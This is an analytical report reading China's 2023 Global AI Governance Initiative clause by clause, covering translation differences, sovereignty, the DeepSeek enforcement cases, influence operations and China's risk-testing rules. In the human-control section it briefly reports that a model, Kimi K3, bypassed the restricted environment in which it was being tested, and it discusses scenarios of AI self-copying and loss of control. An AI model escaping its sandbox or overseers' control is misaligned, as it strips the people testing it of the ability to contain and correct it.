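# China's Global AI Governance Initiative: a clause-by-clause reading

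## The document, its two language versions and its preamble

The Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) is a statement of about two pages in which the Chinese government sets out how it wants the world to develop and govern artificial intelligence. Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in his speech at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Two weeks later, China also took part in the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in *We will work with global community on AI*. The Initiative has a three-paragraph preamble followed by eleven proposals. The original does not number the proposals, so this report refers to them as clauses 1 to 11, in order of appearance.

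On 23 October China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, passed the English text to the Secretary-General. Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, offered it "for your reference" and requested its circulation under five items of the General Assembly's agenda:

- information and communications technologies for sustainable development (item 15)
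- science, technology and innovation for sustainable development (item 19 (a))
- information and telecommunications in the context of international security (item 94)
- the Biological Weapons Convention (item 106)
- countering the criminal use of information and communications technologies (item 108)

None of these agenda items is about AI, and the Initiative does not mention biological weapons, so the selection looks like an attempt to fit a new subject into an existing agenda. The UN issued the letter and its annex on 30 October as document A/78/565. The document number shows only that a member state wanted the text circulated. The Initiative is not a resolution, and the Assembly did not adopt it.

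The Initiative is not binding. It has no signatories, defines none of its terms, sets no deadlines, and provides for no body to monitor or enforce compliance. Its preamble closes with "we would like to suggest the following". China still uses it. The Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a submission to the UN's commission on science and technology for development, reproduces the Initiative unchanged in both languages. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, treats it as the starting point of China's later AI diplomacy.

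### The eleven clauses

| Clause | Subject | Addressee | Main verbs in the English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human wellbeing, sustainable development | States, developers | should |
| 2 | National sovereignty, manipulation and interference | Suppliers, states | should, oppose |
| 3 | AI for good, terrorism and crime, military use | States, developers | must, should |
| 4 | Equal right to develop AI, open source, blocs and barriers | States | should, call for, oppose |
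| 5 | Risk testing, human control | States, developers | should |
| 6 | Privacy and data security | States, developers | should, oppose |
| 7 | Fairness and non-discrimination | Developers, suppliers | should |
| 8 | Ethics rules and review | States | should |
| 9 | Participation and consensus | States | should |
| 10 | Technology for governing AI | States, developers | should |
| 11 | Developing countries, a UN institution | States | should, support |

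Most of the third column is inference, because the text rarely names who has to act. In the official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the usual subject is "we". Only two clauses are more specific. Clause 3, on military AI, names "all countries, especially major countries", and clause 5 names "R&D entities". In the Chinese version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, most of the clauses have no grammatical subject, which is ordinary in Chinese official prose. A sentence such as "we should establish and improve ethical principles" can therefore be a request to other governments, a description of what China is doing at home, or both.

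The English text mostly uses "should". "Must" appears once, at the start of clause 3, but this is not evidence of a stronger obligation, because it translates 应, the same Chinese verb translated as "should" in clauses 1 and 4.

"Oppose" is more pointed, since China uses it for conduct it condemns. It occurs four times, once about the theft and misuse of personal data. The other three concern states using AI to interfere in another country's affairs, forming exclusive groups, and disrupting supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures", which most readers take to mean US chip controls. China's weakest commitment is in clause 11, where it supports *discussions* about establishing an international institution to govern AI, which leaves it free to object to any particular design.

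### The preamble

The first paragraph is a general opening about opportunities and "unpredictable risks". The second, where Chinese policy vocabulary begins, calls on countries to commit to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", to put equal emphasis on development and security, and to help build "a community with a shared future for mankind". Each of these phrases is a set formula with a history in Chinese diplomacy, though they look like padding to a newcomer.

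The four adjectives for security date from 2014. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) defines each of them. Common security means respecting the security of every country. Comprehensive security covers both military and non-traditional threats, cooperative security is achieved through dialogue and negotiation, and sustainable security means resolving conflicts through development. Xi made the formula the first of the Global Security Initiative's six commitments when he launched it in April 2022, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Global Security Initiative*. The concept paper also briefly calls for AI governance frameworks, standards and norms "based on extensive consensus", which is nearly the same wording as in the preamble to the Global AI Governance Initiative.

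"Shared future" is the broadest of the formulas. Xinhua's *China issues white paper on global community of shared future* (2023), published three weeks before the Initiative, dates Xi's idea to 2013. The formula covers three programmes that Xi launched between 2021 and 2023: the Global Development Initiative, the Global Security Initiative and the Global Civilization Initiative, which promotes coexistence between different cultures and political systems. The foreign ministry linked the AI text to all three on the day it was announced. The preamble clearly draws on the first two when it pairs development with security. It draws much less on the third, perhaps only in its references to "human civilization".

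The preamble leaves open what "equal emphasis" requires when development and security conflict, and Chinese scholars lean different ways. Backer (2024), in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]*, reprints several of their essays, including two whose different readings both fit the wording. Lang Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes risk prevention to be the Initiative's main purpose and treats security as the basis that makes governance possible. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, takes the balance itself to be the point and worries as much about a widening gap between rich and poor countries as about unsafe systems.

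In the third paragraph, China calls for countries to exchange information, prevent risks together and agree on frameworks and standards to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". It also welcomes participation by companies, research institutes, civil organizations and individuals. "Controllable" (可控) is the most ambiguous of the four adjectives. In Chinese AI policy it can refer to human control over a machine, state control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology, and the preamble doesn't specify which.

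### Two official languages

The UN document gives English as its original language, so diplomats in New York read the English wording. That wording differs from the Chinese in places, two of them in the preamble.

The third paragraph opens in English with "We call on all countries", but the Chinese is 我们重申, "we reiterate", and the unofficial translation that Backer prints keeps that wording. "Reiterate" probably refers to a speech Xi gave eight weeks earlier. On 23 August 2023, at the Johannesburg summit of the BRICS group (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), Xi (2023), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, urged the members to exchange information, fend off risks and develop frameworks with broad consensus, ending with the same four adjectives. The two passages match almost character for character in Chinese, as shown by the bilingual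 text of *Seeking Development Through Solidarity and Cooperation and Shouldering Our Responsibility for Peace*, the speech's formal title. English readers therefore see a new appeal in what the Chinese text presents as an established position, extended from five countries to all of them.

The second case is the word 安全 (*ānquán*), which covers both "safety" and "security" in English. In writing on AI, "safety" now mostly concerns systems that cause harm through error or by slipping out of control, while "security" mostly concerns attackers or the security of the state. The Chinese preamble uses 安全 three times, twice for security as an aim of countries and once for a quality of the technology, and the shared word makes it easy to move between these meanings. The English preamble uses "security" twice and "secure" once, and "safety" does not appear anywhere in the official English text.

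In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk soon after the announcement, Oxford doctoral candidate Sihao Huang noticed that earlier Chinese statements had used "safety". He thought the change, along with a move away from ethics language, could indicate a turn toward more pragmatic concerns. That is doubtful, because China's English texts used both words before October 2023 and "safety" soon came back. A declaration from the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 both repeat the preamble's four Chinese nouns, which their English versions render as "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness".

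The official English version of Xi's July 2026 speech is even less consistent. It uses "secure and controllable" in one place and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. It also translates the Chinese for "equal emphasis on development and security" as "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which loses the balance with development. Translators' habits explain this better than policy does. An argument that depends on China having chosen "security" over "safety" needs support from the Chinese text.

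### Earlier versions of the same ideas

Much of the wording in the eleven clauses also predates the Initiative. On 16 November 2022, China submitted its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) to a meeting in Geneva of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Xinhua, 2022). The paper contains nearly all of what became clause 8, down to the "responsibilities and power boundaries" of those involved in AI. It also includes language on people-centered AI, AI for good, tiered risk management, human control, privacy, non-discrimination, and opposition to "exclusive groups".

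In the 2022 paper, the subject of almost every demand was "Governments", as in "Governments should require R&D entities to ...". In the Initiative, the subject is "we" or is left out. The Initiative also drops several of the paper's more specific demands. It no longer calls on governments to plan for worst-case scenarios, build an early warning mechanism, arrange emergency and compensation measures, or make it easier for people to revoke consent to the use of their data. It also no longer calls on developers to avoid the "premature use" of technologies with possibly serious consequences.

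The second forerunner is Zhang Jun's speech at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, on 18 July 2023. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) proposed five principles: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, openness, and peaceful use. He specified that control meant humanity should be able to press a "stop button at critical moments" and that "autonomous machine killing" should not occur. Three months later, clause 5 required only in general terms that AI remain under human control, and clause 3 called only for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

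In China's own English version, Zhang also accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs in pursuit of technological hegemony. The UN Security Council's verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (2023), has the plural "certain developed countries". The Initiative repeats the complaint but does not attribute the conduct to any country or countries.

### First readings

On the day of the announcement the foreign ministry issued its own summary. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) sorts the text under development, security and governance, and then lists its "core components":

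- people-centered AI and AI for good
- equality between countries and opposition to ideological blocs
- testing according to levels of risk
- frameworks based on consensus, and discussion of a UN institution
- help for developing countries

The spokesperson's answer omits clause 2, on sovereignty, manipulation and interference, as well as the clauses on privacy (6), non-discrimination (7), ethics review (8) and technology for governance (10). It includes the attack on exclusive groups but not "unilateral coercive measures". Such answers have to be short, and the omissions did not change the text of the Initiative, but the selection suggests what the ministry expected to appeal to a foreign audience. It left out both the protections for individuals and the clause most likely to raise suspicion abroad.

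Huang treated that missing clause as central. Chinese diplomats had for some time asked for rules suited to each country's "national conditions", but Huang observed that sovereignty had now become a separate principle and looked set to become a core tenet of China's AI diplomacy. Huang also emphasized access to AI, which Huang saw as a bid for developing countries' support and a response to American efforts to slow China's chip industry. Third, Huang was hopeful about security. The proposals for testing by risk level and action against terrorist misuse resembled those of the US, the UK and the EU, and Huang thought these "more concrete suggestions" gave democracies something to work on with China without compromising on ethics.

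The earlier documents support Huang's claim about sovereignty. The 2022 paper had asked only that joint research comply with the ethics rules of the countries involved, and Zhang's speech had raised sovereignty mainly in connection with military AI. Clause 2 extends it to every AI product or service that crosses a border. The claim about concreteness is harder to accept. The Initiative added a testing system based on levels of risk, but it did not define risk, list the levels or make anyone responsible for the tests. It also dropped the early warning and compensation measures of 2022. As a result, it gave foreign governments less to hold China to than the 2022 paper it drew on.

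## Human welfare, national sovereignty and the ban on manipulation

Clauses 1 to 3 cover what AI is for, how suppliers and states should behave across borders, and which uses of AI China wants every country to reject. In five places, the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs differs from the official English in ways that affect the meaning:

| Clause | Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
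|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 人类共同福祉 | the common wellbeing of humanity | the wellbeing of humanity |
| 1 | 社会安全 | public safety, the security of society | social security |
| 2 | 接受他国法律管辖 | accept other countries' legal jurisdiction | (missing) |
| 2 | 利用人工智能技术优势 | using an advantage in AI technology | using AI technologies |
| 3 | 遵守适用的国际法 | comply with applicable international law | respect the relevant international laws |

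### Clause 1: wellbeing and its conditions

Clause 1 sets the goal of increasing human wellbeing, on the premises (前提) of ensuring 社会安全 and respecting 人类权益. An AI system that raised incomes but breached either premise would still fail the clause, so what the clause requires depends on what the two Chinese terms cover.

The English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translates 社会安全 as "social security", which most readers will take to mean pensions and unemployment benefits. Chinese has another term for those (社会保障). 社会安全 is a security policy term closer in meaning to "public safety". Xi included it in his 2014 list of eleven fields of national security, and China's emergency law uses it for a class of emergencies that includes terrorist attacks and mass unrest. A government could cite this premise to keep a tool for designing weapons off the market or to ban a chatbot that helps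 people organize a protest.

"Rights and interests of humanity" accurately translates 人类权益, but the Initiative never uses 人权, the standard Chinese term for human rights. 权益 is an everyday legal word for the entitlements and benefits of groups such as consumers or workers, and adding "humanity" makes everyone together the holder. A government could claim to meet this premise by pointing to better harvests or cheaper medicine, while someone whom an algorithm had wrongly put on a watchlist would struggle to invoke it. The duty is also weaker than the one on public safety, which countries have to *ensure*, while they only have to *respect* rights and interests.

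The phrase "people-centered" (以人为本) could refer to individuals or to people in general, because 人 can mean either. China has accepted clearer language elsewhere. It joined the other G20 members in welcoming the group's 2019 AI principles, under which those who build and run AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The Initiative does not withdraw that endorsement, but it gives individuals less text to cite in defense of their rights.

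The clause ends by supporting the use of AI to promote sustainable development, address climate change and protect biodiversity. It offers no money or technology for this and does not mention the electricity that AI consumes.

### Clause 2: what a supplier owes another country

Clause 2 applies to anyone "providing" AI products or services to another country. In Chinese, the supplier has to respect that country's sovereignty, strictly obey its laws and accept its legal jurisdiction. The English leaves out jurisdiction. Without that requirement, a company can follow a country's laws as it understands them while denying that the country's regulators have any authority over it. A company that accepts jurisdiction has to answer the regulators' questions and comply with their orders. Diplomats who work from the UN document therefore see a lighter obligation than readers of the Chinese do.

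The emphasis on sovereignty comes from Chinese internet policy. China Brief's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* traces it to a 2010 white paper that placed the internet within China under "Chinese sovereignty". In 2015 Xi defined "cyber sovereignty" as each country's right to choose its own path of cyber development, model of regulation and internet policies. The Chinese scholars Zhao Jun and Li Wanzhen extended the idea to AI in 2020. Clause 2 turns a principle about a state's control over its own networks into a duty for foreign suppliers.

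The second half of the clause opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order" or endanger their sovereignty. The Chinese text opposes using an *advantage* in AI technology to do so. In October 2023, it was mainly the United States that had such an advantage. China has since caught up in some respects, so the clause now covers Chinese companies as well as American ones. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang 2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report that Chinese models processed more than half of the world's AI text in February 2026.

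The clause does not define "manipulating public opinion". Chinese policy also has an approving term for shaping opinion, 舆论导向 ("guidance of public opinion"), which Wang describes as a core design requirement for AI inside China. The clause does not say how to distinguish such guidance from manipulation. It lists only harms to states and does not mention the people who are deceived.

### An example: a chatbot and a censorship law

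Suppose a company in country A offers a chatbot in country B, where the law requires AI services to remove criticism of the ruling party. Under clause 2, the company should obey that law strictly, so it has to filter the chatbot's answers. If B's regulator finds the filter too weak and orders changes, the Chinese text also bars the company from replying that only A's courts can give it orders. A company that left the criticism in could be accused of interfering in B's "social order".

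The clause does not require the company to tell B's citizens that it filters answers, publish the banned topics or offer a way to complain. Citizens also could not easily argue that the filtering manipulates public opinion, because the Chinese text reads most naturally as treating manipulation as a means of interfering in *another* state, and here B's own government ordered the filtering. The English text lists manipulation as a separate purpose, which leaves slightly more room for the complaint.

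Country B's citizens have their best argument in clause 3, which calls for compliance with applicable international law. If B has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, they can cite its protection of free expression. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

How well Clause 2 protects people depends on their own government's laws. If B instead banned hidden political filtering, or let users see and delete their data, A's company would have to comply, and the clause would help people in B.

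### DeepSeek in Italy

The duty to accept jurisdiction was tested early in Italy. DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, became world-famous in January 2025 for a cheap and capable chatbot. According to Garante privacy's *IA* (2025), the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked two DeepSeek companies on 28 January what personal data they collected, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China.

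The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed their app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's data protection regulation did not apply to them. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, rejected their response. The authority had found that the website still worked in Italy and registered users could still log in, so the companies "unquestionably" offered the service to people there. It declared their data processing unlawful, partly because they had not cooperated with it or appointed an EU representative, and ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its press release, Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), described their reply as "entirely unsatisfactory".

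DeepSeek's reply conflicts with the Chinese text of clause 2, though the company had one possible defence. The duties apply only to those who "provide" AI to another country, which DeepSeek denied doing. The Initiative does not define "providing", whereas EU law specifies when a foreign company counts as offering a service to people in the EU. DeepSeek later undermined this defence in a separate case by telling Italy's competition authority that people in Italy had been able to access its chat website since November 2023.

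DeepSeek was much more cooperative with Italy's competition authority. In April 2025, the authority (AGCM, 2025) opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts. The company asked to see the file, attended a hearing and offered commitments, which became binding in December. It promised to provide permanent warnings and full terms of use in Italian within 90 days, and to work on reducing the errors.

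DeepSeek's record in other countries was just as mixed (Christakis and Raj, *DeepSeek One Year Later*, 2026). In South Korea, the company admitted within days that it had overlooked local law. It withdrew its app on 15 February 2025 and restored it on 28 April, after accepting the regulator's corrections. In the EU, it appointed a representative only on 28 May, a week after Greece's authority ordered it to. Italy's block was still in force in January 2026.

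Christakis and Raj attribute the difference mainly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, Korea's stricter rule on local representatives, and the value of the Korean market. They also allow that a company with fewer than 200 employees may not have been able to cope with so many regulators at once. None of these explanations involves the Initiative, and a regulator that wants a Chinese company to accept its authority still has to rely on its own powers.

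### Influence operations

It is harder to test states' conduct against the passage on manipulation, because those who run influence campaigns hide who they are. In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that it had closed accounts linked to one Russian and one Iranian operation.

The Russians ran a fake research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Some of their work seemed to target domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. They also recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These researchers produced much of the institute's published material without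 AI. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Iranian operation used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles.

Both operations are clearly the kind of conduct the English text opposes. The Chinese wording fits them less well because Russia and Iran weren't exploiting an advantage in AI, since their operators used an American company's public product.

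OpenAI has reported similar activity from China. In June 2026, its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of banned accounts that probably originated there. In February, ChatGPT had refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). These are an American company's findings about its own users, and they don't show who in the Chinese government, if anyone, approved the work. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) thinks AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but leaves open how much they affect public opinion.

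### Whom sovereignty protects

Wang objects to the principle of sovereignty itself. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that damages the national image, so developers filter both the training data and the answers. Because Chinese models are cheap and many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and adapt them, some of this filtering also reaches users abroad. Wang argues that clauses like this one then encourage the view that state authority comes before international human rights standards in governing digital services across borders. Wang also points out that China's proposals make no commitment to freedom of expression or access to information, and the Initiative's text contains none.

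Wang's evidence includes a study of Sunflower, a chatbot that Uganda launched in October 2025. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit working with the government, built it on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, tested Sunflower in Luganda, a local language, asking each question three times. The answers were balanced on Taiwanese history and international politics but followed Beijing's line on other subjects. Sunflower called China a democracy with Chinese characteristics, avoided criticizing China's human rights record and firmly denied that Xi is a dictator. When the researchers asked about Chinese competition with Ugandan businesses, two of the three answers mentioned only benefits.

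Sunflower also gave a lenient answer about Uganda's own politicians, attributing the very high pay of members of parliament, who set their own salaries, to hard work and the need to attract talent. Alibaba's own Qwen models readily mention that the pay is controversial, so this answer doesn't simply repeat the original model's output. The adaptation in Uganda may have introduced the leniency, although the study doesn't establish how.

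This was a small test of one chatbot in one language. It supports Wang's claim that Beijing's preferred views can survive when developers abroad adapt a Chinese model, but it does not show that anyone in China set out to influence Ugandans. The case also reveals a gap in clause 2. Alibaba published a model and Ugandans turned it into a service, so it is unclear who "provided" what to whom. If Uganda's government is content with the result, no state has suffered any of the harms the clause lists.

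China replies that sovereignty gives poorer countries a choice. On 6 July 2026, Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance that digital sovereignty means countries can choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides" (Xinhua, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*, 2026).

Sunflower shows why that appeals to governments. Uganda has more than 40 languages, and Sunbird's chief executive said big technology companies would not cover them because doing so was unprofitable. A free Chinese model made the project affordable. But Jia was defending a government's freedom to choose its suppliers, while Wang is worried about what citizens can find out after it chooses. Uganda can benefit from that freedom and still leave its citizens worse informed about their parliament.

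### Clause 3: common values, crime and war

Clause 3 ties "AI for good" (智能向善) to international law and to six values: peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. The Chinese text is firmer on international law because it calls for compliance, while the English calls for respect. Neither version names a treaty, so governments can disagree about which rules apply.

Xi presented the same six values at the UN General Assembly in 2015 as the "common values of humanity" (全人类共同价值). Official Chinese usage distinguishes them from "universal values" (普世价值), which the Communist Party treats as a label for Western political ideas. Document No. 9, a 2013 Party directive, listed the promotion of universal values among the ideological threats to the Party's rule. Under the "common values" formula, all peoples share the six aspirations, but each country may interpret them in its own way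 and none should impose its model on others. Sunflower defended calling China a democracy with much the same reasoning, arguing that standards can't be compared between cultures.

This flexibility has some merit. Established democracies also disagree about the limits of free speech, and a list meant for every UN member has to leave some room for interpretation. But when two governments disagree about whether an AI system serves "freedom", they can't use the clause to settle the question.

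The sentence on terrorism and organized crime is easier for other governments to accept, and Huang saw it as a possible basis for cooperation. But it does not identify any particular danger, such as help with building weapons, or set up a way to share warnings. Governments would also have to agree on who counts as "extreme forces" (极端势力) before they could act together, which could be difficult. A 2017 regulation in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, counts face veils and "abnormal" beards as signs of extremism.

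On military AI, the clause asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude". It does not prohibit any weapon or require a human to approve an attack, so it would be hard to show that a country had violated it.

China has stayed out of some more detailed statements on military AI. In February 2023 it endorsed a general call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague. Wang notes that it declined to endorse the blueprint for ethical, human-centric military AI that dozens of countries backed at the Seoul summit in September 2024. It also opted out of the joint declaration at the next summit, in Spain in early 2026. Wang sees a wider reluctance to endorse commitments from forums that China doesn't favor. That may be right, but the United States also opted out in Spain, so the 2026 refusal is weaker evidence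 of a specifically Chinese position.

China accepted a more specific limit in direct talks with the United States. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which is nearly the wording of clause 3. The nuclear statement is more demanding than the clause because it identifies a decision that governments must not hand over to a machine. However, it covers only that decision, and the two leaders did not agree on any way to verify compliance.

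## Risk testing, human control, privacy and non-discrimination

Clauses 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 cover how developers test AI systems, who controls them, what data they use and whom they discriminate against. Since issuing the Initiative, China has written domestic rules on most of these subjects, which give some idea of how its regulators interpreted the clauses.

### Clause 5: how testing by risk level would work

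The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", so an AI system's risk level determines which tests it has to pass. The ministry's Chinese text, 风险等级测试评估体系, could also mean a set of tests to determine that level. A regulator would need to do both, first grading an AI system's risk and then applying tests suited to the grade.

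Under tiered and category-based management (分类分级管理), regulators sort systems by type, such as medical diagnosis or music recommendation, grade them by how much harm they could do, and set duties accordingly. A diagnostic tool might need outside testing and a doctor's approval of each result, while a music service might only have to register.

Agile governance (敏捷治理) means revising rules as the technology changes instead of waiting for one comprehensive law. It is the dominant approach in Chinese scholarship on the subject, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) describes the practice as "small-incision" lawmaking, with separate rules for particular technologies and uses.

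Agile governance can loosen rules as well as tighten them, and the rules on AI companions, chatbots that offer users a continuing emotional relationship, show both. Regulators published a draft in December 2025, and the final version took effect on 15 July 2026. Concordia AI (2026), in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, reports that regulators banned virtual partners for minors but dropped a requirement for a human to take over in emergencies, such as when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Providers now only have to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

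Clause 5 does not define the risk levels, specify who does the testing or set a consequence for failing. A government could therefore rate its own systems as low-risk, let their developers test them, publish nothing and still claim to follow the clause.

### What China has decided at home

Chinese regulators soon began using the Initiative as a template. In early November 2023, an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, proposed it as a guiding framework for technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. In September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, which it said was meant to implement the Initiative. Version 2.0 followed a year later, with five risk levels determined by three factors, which SESEC lists in *TC260 Published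 AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

| Clause 5 leaves open | China's domestic answer |
|---|---|
| The levels | Low, moderate, considerable, major, extremely serious |
| What separates them | The system's use, level of intelligence and scale of use |
| Who tests | Developers, who may hire outside assessors |
| What follows a failure | No penalty in the Framework; recalls in high-risk sectors under a 2026 policy on AI agents |

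The Framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. They describe the grading system as still fairly high-level, with each sector's regulator expected to adapt it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal grading standard.

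Most of the newest rules concern AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. On 8 May 2026, the CAC issued "implementation opinions" on agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* (2026). City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* explains that high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves.

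This is close to what clause 5 describes. However, "opinions" are policy guidance, and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) treats them as preparation for later regulation. By the end of July, standard setters had published draft safety requirements for how agents interact and begun work on a mandatory national standard, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). The Framework is also now at version 3.0, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) says this version includes a separate framework for managing agent risks.

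China's most exact thresholds concern content. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes a 2025 national standard for generative AI. Providers must exclude any training data source that is more than 5% "illegal or undesirable information". They must also check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data, and 96% must pass if people do the checking. Finally, they must test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In China, "undesirable" content includes political criticism, so a model can do well on these tests because it is heavily censored.

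Outsiders can rarely see the results of safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results published by launch day. The companies may have tested more models privately, and some of these releases predate the Initiative. Clause 5 requires AI that people can review and monitor but doesn't specify that those people should include the public, so publishing nothing doesn't breach it.

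### One risk, from definition to test

Clause 5 expressly mentions human control, so loss of control is a useful risk to follow through the Framework. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence.

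A scenario like this is hard to test for, so a more practical definition is needed. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security research center at Tsinghua University, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed its own: either the system does not operate in line with the goals humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition could apply to an agent that deletes files it was supposed to sort, even if its operator can stop it at any time.

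The Framework then sets out a principle, "trustworthy application and prevention of loss of control", followed by measures. Humans should make the final decision at critical stages, and systems should have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Developers should also test regularly whether a model could get out of control. In the glossary's English, developers "will be required" to do this, but the Chinese text says only that they test regularly. The Framework does not specify what the test involves or which result should stop a release.

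In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restricted environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times.

### Who has to keep AI under human control

Clause 5 places the duty of human control on "R&D entities" (研发主体), meaning the companies and laboratories that build AI. It doesn't expressly cover a hospital that installs a system, a police force that acts on its output or an army that puts it in a drone. On military use, clause 3 calls only for countries to be prudent. An army that develops its own systems is arguably an R&D entity, but the duty would then cover only its work as a developer, not its decisions in the field.

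Developers also lose much of their control over a model once they publish its weights, because they cannot recall the copies or switch them off as they could a chatbot they run themselves. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 of the Framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. They found its remedy unsatisfying because it only proposes stronger assessment of how flaws spread from these models to others built on them.

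The 2026 opinions on agents partly fill the gap by giving users the final say over an agent's decisions. This protects the person who instructs the agent, but does less for a patient or job applicant whose case the agent handles.

The meaning of "control" also matters here. It varies widely in Chinese policy, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* in July 2026, and different meanings lead to different checks on the same chatbot. A censor would look for banned opinions, a security engineer would try to break in, and an industrial planner would ask whether it runs on Chinese chips. None of these checks would necessarily show whether the chatbot's operators can stop it.

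Clause 5 uses the phrase 处于人类控制之下 ("under human control"), which suggests human control over machines more clearly than the preamble's 可控 ("controllable"). But the clause doesn't specify which humans. Sheehan and Singer think the Party worries both about AI escaping human control and about AI escaping the Party's control. A shutdown switch could address both concerns, while a filter against political criticism would address only the second.

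### Xi on loss of control

In his speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for measures to "ensure that AI is always under human control", including laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Early warning and emergency measures had appeared in China's 2022 position paper but not in the Initiative, so Xi was returning to some of the specifics that clause 5 lacks.

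Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had described it as a risk of future technologies in general. But she doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. One possible sign of such concern is Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), since "inherent" risks could include flaws in a model's design.

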